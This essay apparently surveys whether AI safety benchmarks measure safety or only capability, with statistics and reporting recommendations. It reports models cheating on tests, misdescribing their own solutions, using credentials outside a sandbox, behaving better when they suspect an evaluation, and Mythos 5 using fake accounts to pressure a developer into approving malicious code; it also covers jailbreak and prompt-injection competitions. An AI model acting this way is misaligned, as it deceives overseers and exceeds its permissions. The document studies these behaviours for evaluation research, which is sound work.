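A low rate on one set of tasks may also not carry over to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted banned shortcuts in tests of hacking skill, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. If the runs are independent, the difference between any two of the OpenAI models could be due to chance, so these figures show no clear improvement from one version to the next. They can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the models and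 tasks differ.

### Agreement and conflict with the 2024 results

The newer audits match the findings of Ren and colleagues most clearly on tests of recognition. ETHICS, which tests recognition of moral norms, correlated with capability at 0.82 in 2024. R-Judge, which tests recognition of unsafe actions, correlated with MMLU at 0.71 when scored by balanced accuracy. BBQ accuracy again behaved like a reasoning test.

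Results for behaviour are less consistent. Among the 2024 chat models, jailbreak resistance correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43. Wang and colleagues found correlations of +0.08 in their original sample and +0.34 in the larger one, where the interval (0.03 to 0.60) just excludes zero. The two studies used different attacks and different measures of capability, so the change in sign need not mean the earlier result was wrong. Heavier safety training in the most capable recent models would also produce this change.

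In early results on unwanted behaviour without an attacker, more capable models were more sycophantic in 2024 (−0.67) and blackmailed or leaked more in the original sample of 2026 (−0.44). *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* suggests that such correlations may change as models improve. The weaker relation in the larger sample is consistent with this, but the data are too uncertain to confirm it.

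### What a knowledge test leaves out

The composite of MMLU and GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.60 with task success in τ²-bench, so it accounts for only about a third (0.60² = 0.36) of the variation in the models' task ranks. Some of the remaining variation is chance, but some is probably skill at planning and using tools.

This matters for a benchmark such as AgentHarm, where incompetence can look like safety. Suppose that skill as an agent has a correlation of 0.6 with the knowledge composite. Suppose also that AgentHarm safety has a correlation of −0.5 with that skill, only because weak agents fail at harmful tasks, and therefore −0.3 with the composite. The usual formula for the correlation between safety and agent skill after adjusting for knowledge gives

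(−0.5 − (−0.3)·0.6) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.6²)) = −0.42

The adjustment has removed very little. A weak agent would still seem safer than a strong one with the same knowledge, and an auditor could mistake that difference for the effect of safety training.

In the real data, AgentHarm safety had an adjusted correlation of −0.23 with task success. Such an effect would produce a negative correlation, but the interval, from −0.79 to +0.23, is also consistent with no effect. Wang and colleagues piloted a tool-use benchmark, but models scored higher on it for following strict syntax in their tool commands. An agent-specific baseline would have to separate the ability to finish a task from the ability to format a command.

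## Whether robustness needs research of its own

Separating robustness from capability matters less if robustness improves with capability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that it largely does, and so measuring it may deserve less effort. Researchers who study security or high-stakes uses disagree, although they often mean something different by robustness.

### The case that robustness comes with competence

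In the experiment described earlier, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variance in how consistently models answered 24 versions of the same question. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which range from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). The versions combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of irrelevant noise in the text and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Consistent answers did not have to be correct.

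A 10-point rise in performance went with a rise of about 10.5 points in consistency. On IMDB, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. In ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, robustness and performance correlated at 0.91.

The proposed explanation is that questions a model finds easy stay easy however they are worded, so rewording acts as noise that changes the answer only where the model was unsure. If this is right, models will become consistent on each task as they master it, and developers can already rely on them for older tasks that researchers have dropped as too easy.

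### What the 92.4% measures

In the published results, differences between the six datasets account for about 87% of the variance in performance, and differences between models on the same dataset account for the other 13%. The close fit therefore shows mainly that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones. It is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models will be more consistent on the same task, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know.

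In the ToRR scores for 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where most models do well, but −0.11 on FinQA, a harder set of financial questions. Much of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest performance (4%) and the highest robustness (63%) on FinQA. Leaving it out raises the FinQA correlation to 0.61. ToRR bases robustness on the gap between a model's best and worst scores on each question, so a model that always fails a question counts as perfectly robust on it.

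Accuracy and consistency are also partly linked by arithmetic, since a model that is always right is always consistent. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a random baseline. If a model answers each version correctly with the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all 24 right is p²⁴, which is 48% for p = 0.97 and 0.5% for p = 0.8. All the models were well above this baseline.

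But the baseline treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a model gets every version of 90% of yes-or-no questions right and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency is 90%, far above the 29% baseline, only because its errors fall on a few questions. If the same number of errors were spread over all the questions, so that the model failed one or two versions of each, its consistency would be zero. Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on hard questions, not that competence guarantees consistency.

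The two gpt-oss models described earlier show that models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in consistency. Their 22-point gap in consistency on BoolQ is unlikely to be due to chance, given 100 questions. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in performance accompanied a 40-point difference in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues regard such differences as modest compared with the overall trend. For a user, though, they can mean that a model changes its answer on almost half of the questions rather than about a fifth.

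The researchers acknowledge that their experiments left out closed models, strong attacks and tasks that involve tools. Their results support less emphasis on measuring the effects of harmless rewording on nearly solved tasks, but not less emphasis on robustness in general.

### When the last few percent matter

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to the objection that capable enough models will also be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Two agents with the same imperfect success rate can differ greatly in reliability.

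They measure outcome consistency by running each task t several times, calculating the share of successful runs pₜ, and averaging (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks. Agents with the same overall success rate can get very different scores. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks and scores 1. The second has a 60% chance on every task and scores 0.04. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second has only an 8% chance of completing any given task five times in a row.

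Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to rewording varied substantially, and the newest models did modestly better.

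These results do not show that reliability is independent of capability. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and changes in data format, so these two measures, which make up two ninths of the overall score, had little room to improve. Like ToRR, the consistency measure also gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time, which may help explain why some small models look so consistent. Calibration and compliance with rules did improve noticeably in recent models.

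The stronger argument for separate research concerns the harm that failures cause. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself. The kind of failure matters too. Two file-management agents might have the same success rate, but one puts documents in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other permanently deletes them. In aviation, US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

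Ordinary benchmarks are too small to confirm anything close to that. If an agent passes 100 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even that many tests could miss failures concentrated in a group of cases, like the hidden subsets of X-rays described earlier. The remaining failures therefore become harder to measure as models approach perfect scores.

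### When an adversary looks for the failures

An average over randomly chosen inputs says little about security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 26 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the attacker needs 460, so the lower rate makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

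These were the highest and lowest success rates in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants tried to make agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, code and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model sometimes failed. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would, so the rates probably overstate how often a single attempt would succeed in practice.

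Capability only weakly predicted how well models resisted attacks. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models did slightly better, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for the least capable model to 0.5% for the most capable. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

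An earlier competition gave a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more resistant than the much smaller GPT-4o, which fits the paper's wider conclusion that security need not increase with capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from that competition and found that GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variance in resistance.

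AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get around one leading system's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours to get around those of another system released six months later. A comparison of two systems cannot isolate the cause, but in those six months several companies had added training and monitoring specifically to stop such misuse. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so these defences have made attacks harder but have not solved the problem.

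### Whether resistance grows with model size

Models in competitions differ in training as well as size, so the results don't isolate the effect of size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) separated the two better by using classifiers built from two families of language models, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. It counted only attacks on texts that a model had classified correctly beforehand, so a small model's ordinary mistakes could not make it look less robust.

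Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks more successful. Refusal of harmful requests improved steadily with size, but those models had already received safety training.

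Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of resistance.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of defence and attack. Their results for one model follow roughly

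A = c·Dˢ

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training, A is the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and c and s are fitted constants. The exponent s was below 1 for every model. If s = 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation raises the attacker's cost by only 41%. Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour, so defence might eventually gain the advantage, but only if the trend continues well beyond the models tested.

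The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. With ten attempts allowed, the most computationally intensive of three attacks succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against the small model and 73% against the large one. Success rates for the other two attacks fell only from 99% to 97% and 94%. The computation needed for the most intensive attack to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold, mostly because the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters and needs correspondingly more computation per query.

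Training can greatly change the robustness of a model of fixed size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, after successive stages of training. The attack that needed the fewest resources succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example conversations, and on 90% after two further stages. In a different model, dedicated safety training reduced the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of another from 36% to 67%. Gains from robustness research can therefore fail to carry over to other attacks, just as gains from general capability can.

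On the theoretical side, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give a mathematical reason to expect larger models to be more robust. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their main result limits the worst expected error R when the tasks move a distance r away from those expected:

R(r) ≤ L + C₁·r·√(d/m) + C₂·r²/√N + O(1/N)

Here L is the error without any shift, d is the number of input features and N is the number of examples in the prompt. Model size is represented by m, the width of each attention head, a component that relates different parts of the text to one another. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on r, m or N, and O(1/N) is a remainder that shrinks as N grows. Making m four times larger halves the term containing it, so the model can tolerate a shift about twice as large for the same increase in that term.

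The proof covers a much simpler system than a modern language model. It assumes a single layer of linear attention, linear regression tasks with normally distributed data, and training that has found the best possible solution. In that case, the model estimates the task's coefficients by ridge regression:

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the example inputs, y the example answers, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how strongly the estimate is pulled towards zero. This formula does not contain m. Size enters the proof through a separate assumption that a model's sensitivity to changes in the task is at most proportional to √(d/m). The researchers verified the key derivations with the proof checker Lean, but that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A lower upper limit also does not guarantee a lower actual error.

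Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by giving some of the examples in the prompt wrong labels. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model kept its accuracy above 70%. This tolerance correlated strongly with accuracy on clean examples (0.90). Part of that correlation comes from how tolerance is defined, because a model that scores below 70% on clean examples fails the test even with no wrong labels. Among the more capable models, tolerance did not always increase with size. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tolerated slightly more wrong labels than the 7-billion version. The researchers describe these experiments as qualitative support and do not claim that their formula holds for real attacks.

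### Working on what scale will not fix

Ordinary progress can also reduce a robustness problem without removing it. Taori and colleagues concluded that more data alone would not close the accuracy gap on new photographs, and that doing so would require new ideas. Later work on CLIP qualifies this, since training on more diverse pictures did help on many tests with shifted data.

Ren and colleagues use this difference to argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve and leave the others to the people already working on capability. They call this a "bitter lesson" argument, after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. Safety research on a problem that larger models will soon solve may be wasted. The waste would be especially harmful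 if AI begins to automate AI research and safety researchers have only a small share of the available computing power.

The correlations used to choose problems come from past models and can change. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was negative in the 2024 audit and slightly positive in the larger 2026 one. Safety research may itself cause such changes. Howe and colleagues found that refusal improved steadily with size in models with safety training, and they think the training explains the improvement. If they are right, a developer who saw the trend and stopped the training would remove its cause. Ren and colleagues themselves regard training methods that make safety rise with capability as the ideal.

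Timing also matters. Suppose a service handles a million requests a year and has two problems. One affects 6.4% of requests in the first year, but better models halve that rate every year. The other affects 2% of requests every year. Over the first three years, the shrinking problem causes 112,000 failures and the constant one causes 60,000. It takes until the seventh year for the constant problem to cause more failures in total. A method that quickly halves either rate would therefore prevent more failures in the early years if applied to the problem that scale will eventually solve.

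Raising capability to gain robustness also has risks. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but malicious users could do more harm with them. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering viruses, compared with people who used only the internet. A more capable model may resist more attacks and still be more dangerous overall, because an attacker who succeeds can do more harm with it.

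Users, however, benefit from a robustness gain even when it comes from general capability. Someone who needs a model to sort customer complaints cares how often it makes mistakes, not whether the improvement came from a special method or a larger network. The source matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for that method, or to a regulator who has to consider what else the larger model can do.

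### Which kinds of robustness the evidence covers

The evidence that robustness comes with competence is strongest for harmless changes in wording and format on tasks that models have nearly mastered. It comes from models answering questions rather than from agents, and it is stronger when comparing tasks than when comparing models on the same task. There is also evidence that larger models better resist some deliberate attacks, but mainly on simple classification tasks or after safety training.

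The case for separate research rests on other kinds of robustness: repeating a success, avoiding rare but severe failures, handling photographs from new sources and resisting a persistent attacker. The two sides' evidence overlaps most directly on rewording, where Rabanser and colleagues also found some improvement in newer models. Neither they nor Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested attacks, so their results cannot show whether a model that handles rewording well also resists an attacker.

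## How a robustness or safety gain should be reported

The same robustness score can represent a large gain or none at all, depending on the baseline. Researchers were already adjusting robustness scores for ordinary accuracy before the ImageNet testbed.

### Corruption metrics that adjusted for accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. For a classifier f and one kind of corruption, the corruption error is

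CE = Σₛ E(f, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s)

where E is the error rate and s the severity. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage.

A network that classifies clean pictures better will usually have a lower mCE too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a measure that subtracts each network's error on clean pictures:

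Relative CE = Σₛ (E(f, s) − E_clean(f)) / Σₛ (E(AlexNet, s) − E_clean(AlexNet))

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative CE did not improve. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the change in relative robustness as negligible in their abstract and as a decline in a figure caption.

For example, suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error to 80%. ResNet-50's error on corrupted pictures averages 0.767 times AlexNet's, which would make it 61.4% here. ResNet-50 would still make fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted pictures, but the corruption would raise its error by 37.5 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative CE would be 1.03.

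Relative CE can improve even when a network has only become worse. If ResNet-50's clean error rose to 30% while its error on corrupted pictures stayed the same, its relative CE would improve to 0.86. The measure also treats AlexNet's loss of accuracy on corrupted pictures as normal for every network, whatever its accuracy. A year later, Taori and colleagues replaced that assumption with a trend fitted to many ordinary models. They also said that robustness measurements should control for accuracy, because researchers typically argued for a method just by showing a higher score on a robustness test.

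Ren and colleagues say that later work moved away from the adjusted corruption metrics, but the evidence is mixed. Their only example is the paper that introduced CLIP. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also fits their account, since it summarised its ImageNet-C results with average error and mCE, both of which tend to improve with clean accuracy. But *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) used relative mCE to check that gains were not a by-product of clean accuracy, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) still listed both mCE and relative mCE as basic metrics.

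### Three recommendations for safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues conclude from this history that norms for using benchmarks are weak. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers have a reason to raise it in any way they can, including by training a more capable model. Companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants. People also tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

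They make three recommendations:

- Anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that do not rise with capability.
- Developers should claim better safety only if they have made differential progress, and should recheck old benchmarks as training techniques change.

Reporting a benchmark's correlation with general capability takes little work, but it describes the benchmark and not any particular method. As an example of designing a metric to reduce that correlation, Ren and colleagues point to RMS calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy. Few safety properties have a formula that can be split this way, so developers who want to show differential progress will usually need a capability-matched baseline, and there are several ways to construct one.

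### One safety claim against four baselines

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, B, resists 86% of jailbreak attempts, up from 74% for its predecessor, A. The developer credits a new training method that makes the model consider consequences before it acts. But B is also more capable, scoring 72 on a knowledge index to A's 60.

The outside baselines are ten earlier models trained without the method. Their knowledge scores are evenly spaced from 46 to 64 and average 55, and the models resist 70% of attempts on average. All the numbers are invented, and the trends are straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple.

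| Baseline | Expected score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor A | 74.0% | +12.0 |
| Copy of B trained without the method | 81.0% | +5.0 |
| Trend in knowledge | 83.6% | +2.4 |
| Trend in knowledge and agent skill | 88.8% | −2.8 |
| Trend in training compute | 78.0% | +8.0 |

Comparing B with its copy isolates the method's effect on this model. The copy has the same knowledge score but resists 81% of attempts, compared with 86% for B, so the method added 5 points. With 1,000 independent attempts against each model, the 95% interval for this gain runs from about 1.8 to 8.2 points, which excludes zero. But the method also raised B's agent skill score from 66 to 74, so the comparison can't show whether other training that made B a better agent would have helped as much. It also can't show whether the method would work on another model.

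Comparing B with the trend in knowledge shows how far it exceeds ordinary models of equal knowledge. Resistance rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of knowledge, so B's expected score is 70 + 0.8 × 17 = 83.6%. B scores 2.4 points above this, and the copy scores 2.6 points below. The method therefore works, but it mainly raises an unusually vulnerable model to the score its knowledge predicts.

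This baseline is also uncertain, because no earlier model scored above 64 and B scored 72. The 95% prediction interval extends on each side by

t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of baseline models, s their scatter around the line, x the new model's capability and x̄ the average. The multiplier t is 2.31 for ten models. If s is 3 points, the interval for B is ±9.7 points, compared with ±7.3 for a model of average knowledge. Even the wider interval assumes that the trend stays straight beyond the range of the earlier models.

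Noise in the capability scores causes a different error. If a fifth of the variation in knowledge scores is random, the fitted slope will on average be 80% of the true one, so a fitted slope of 0.8 would mean a true slope of 1.0. Even with no safety method, a model whose true knowledge is 17 points above average would then appear 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 points safer than the trend predicts, which is more than B's whole advantage.

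Adjusting for several capabilities at once isolates the part of the score that none of them predicts. In the invented data, the fitted equation is

expected score = 70 + 0.4·(knowledge − 55) + 0.5·(agent skill − 50)

B is now 2.8 points below expectation and the copy is 3.8 points below. The method's contribution has shrunk from 5 points to 1, because the rise in agent skill accounts for the other 4 in the equation. If considering consequences makes the model both a better agent and harder to misuse, this adjustment removes a real effect of the method. The dispute over CLIP's training data was similar. Adding capability measures also requires more models. If agent skill varies by about 4 points around its trend with knowledge, the interval for B is still about ±9.5 points.

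Matching on training compute measures what a developer achieved with a given amount of computation. B used ten times as much as a typical earlier model, and a tenfold increase had previously added 8 points of resistance, so its expected score is 78%. But the copy without the method already scores 81%, because better training data made B more knowledgeable than its compute predicted. This comparison wrongly credits the method with those 3 points.

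Ren and colleagues checked their capability scores against training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with compute and 0.79 with capability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.15 with compute and −0.31 with capability, so the two measures are not always interchangeable. The compute estimate also leaves out data quality.

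The developer could accurately report that the method reduced successful jailbreaks on this model from 19% to 14% while agent skill rose, and that the trends do not clearly show that B is safer than its capability predicts. The 12-point figure is still useful to a customer replacing A with B, as long as the developer doesn't credit all of it to the method. The four matched baselines support different claims, so a developer should choose the baseline that fits the wording of the claim.

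Wang and colleagues also want every safety score to come with a statement of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were evaluated. The list of models matters because the choice of models can change the result. Their own apparent trade-off disappeared when they went from seven models to 18.

### What current safety benchmarks make it possible to report

Many benchmarks don't support even a simple comparison of two scores. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates and 89% use fixed, predefined data. If a benchmark's makers don't document the sources of random variation, users can't easily tell an improvement from noise. On a test with 200 independent questions, for example, a rise from 90% to 93% has a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +8.5 points. Although 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, most do so only in a disclaimer.

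Pass–fail rates also don't measure how much harm a failure does, so a model could improve its score by avoiding many minor failures while the few serious ones remain. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, which include documenting what a benchmark leaves out, recording exact model versions and measuring uncertainty. They also suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

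calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests in a collection of real conversations. The formula multiplies each category's share of requests by the fraction the model doesn't refuse. By this calculation, about one in 91,000 requests would be a self-harm request that the model complies with, and about one in 110 would be a sexual one. Two of the paper's four published results do not match the formula. The paper gives 0.12% for sexual content, where the formula gives 0.90%, and 1.15% for violence and extremism, where it gives 0.15%. The main point still holds with the corrected figures, since fairly similar refusal rates correspond to very different exposure.

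But weighting by use can mislead when the goal is to compare models. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. Yu and colleagues still estimate 14 times more potential harm for GPT-5.6-Sol, largely because they assume it reaches 59% of users and Claude Sonnet 5 reaches 3%. This estimate helps decide which product to fix first, but it doesn't show which model is safer.

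The ten recommendations don't include a comparison with general capability. Even on a benchmark that follows all ten, a developer could raise its score just by training a larger model.

### How Anthropic reported safety in 2026

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards mostly compare safety results with those of earlier Claude models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes its resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the results of standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

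The card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer to accounting for capability. Anthropic reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models. This gives some context, but it isn't a matched comparison because it doesn't include an expected score for a model of Sonnet 5's capability. In one set of cyberattack tests, the model refused malicious requests more reliably but also refused more harmless ones, so reporting only the refusals of malicious requests would have overstated the improvement.

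A model with a better safety score can also pose a higher risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking advance in capability over Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment section, the company considered the model its best aligned yet but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. For example, if a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

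Risk ratings need not follow the scores either. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low with Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. As part of the case for a low rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with past models as a reason to think that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is the problem of extrapolating beyond the baseline models.

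The size of a reported safety gain can depend heavily on the earlier model chosen for comparison. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives rates of 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is therefore more than 90% lower than for Mythos 5, but almost the same as for Opus 5.5.

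Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment remains low, but complains that Anthropic collects many numbers, sees them rise, and then ultimately relies on impressions to decide whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Stating in advance which result would change the rating would partly answer this complaint.

These cards all come from Anthropic, and other laboratories may report differently. But OpenAI follows at least one of the same weak practices, since it also relies on BBQ accuracy, as described earlier.

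### When a model suspects a test

A safety score can also improve because the model recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it considers this, the tests are weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. If the same 96% applied to a test with a 3.1% failure rate, and all the failures fell in the other 4% of cases, the model would fail in 78% of those cases. The real figure is probably far lower, since considering the possibility need not change behaviour, but the average score can't rule out 78%.

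Anthropic looked for test awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that the card hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to adjust the safety results.

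A small experiment shows what such an estimate could look like. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable models (the same models as Mythos, with stricter safeguards) a task that tempted them to cheat. In half the conditions, peralice added a sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
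|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but the gap between the models doubled from 23 to 46 points when they were told about the benchmark. A developer who reported only the right-hand column would count the effect of recognising a test as part of a general improvement. The result is tentative and comes from one task. According to the same post, Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, which at first made real cheating look like a grading error.

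During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Matching models on capability would not settle the question, because the ability to recognise a test may also grow with capability. Repeating the test with different cues that the model is being evaluated would be more informative.

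### Objections to strict reporting rules

The most practical objection is cost, since training a second copy of a frontier model just to leave out one method would be very expensive. It costs less if the method comes late in training, because both copies can share everything before it. Otherwise a developer could run the comparison on a smaller model and disclose that, although the effect may not be the same in the larger one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations also take resources and could widen inequalities between research groups. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow would keep outside researchers from publishing competing results.

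Some comparisons require information that developers keep private. The method with two in-distribution tests requires knowing the training data, and compute matching requires knowing how much compute was used. Ren and colleagues could estimate compute for only 21 of 26 chat models, even though the models had open weights. Capability scores are easier to disclose because they reveal little about training. Anthropic already keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it could plot safety results against that index without publishing its training data.

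Developers could also manipulate a matched baseline. In the invented example, B would exceed the trend by 6.4 points instead of 2.4 if its developer reported a knowledge score 5 points lower. Choosing unusually unsafe models for the baseline would also inflate B's margin. Both would be harder if an outside evaluator ran the capability tests and chose the comparison models.

A strict rule might also discourage useful work. If every method had to produce a model above the trend, the invented method would be rejected, even though it prevented about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks on B. Taori and colleagues say that training more accurate models is useful, and they object only to confusing this with robustness. Rules about what a developer may claim are therefore easier to justify than rules about which research should be published or funded.

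Some safety claims hold whether or not general capability explains the gain. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the increase, mentioned earlier, in the time AISI's experts needed to get around safeguards as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure is enough for someone who relies on the safeguards, but to credit a particular defence with the increase, AISI or the developer would have to attack the same model with that defence switched off.
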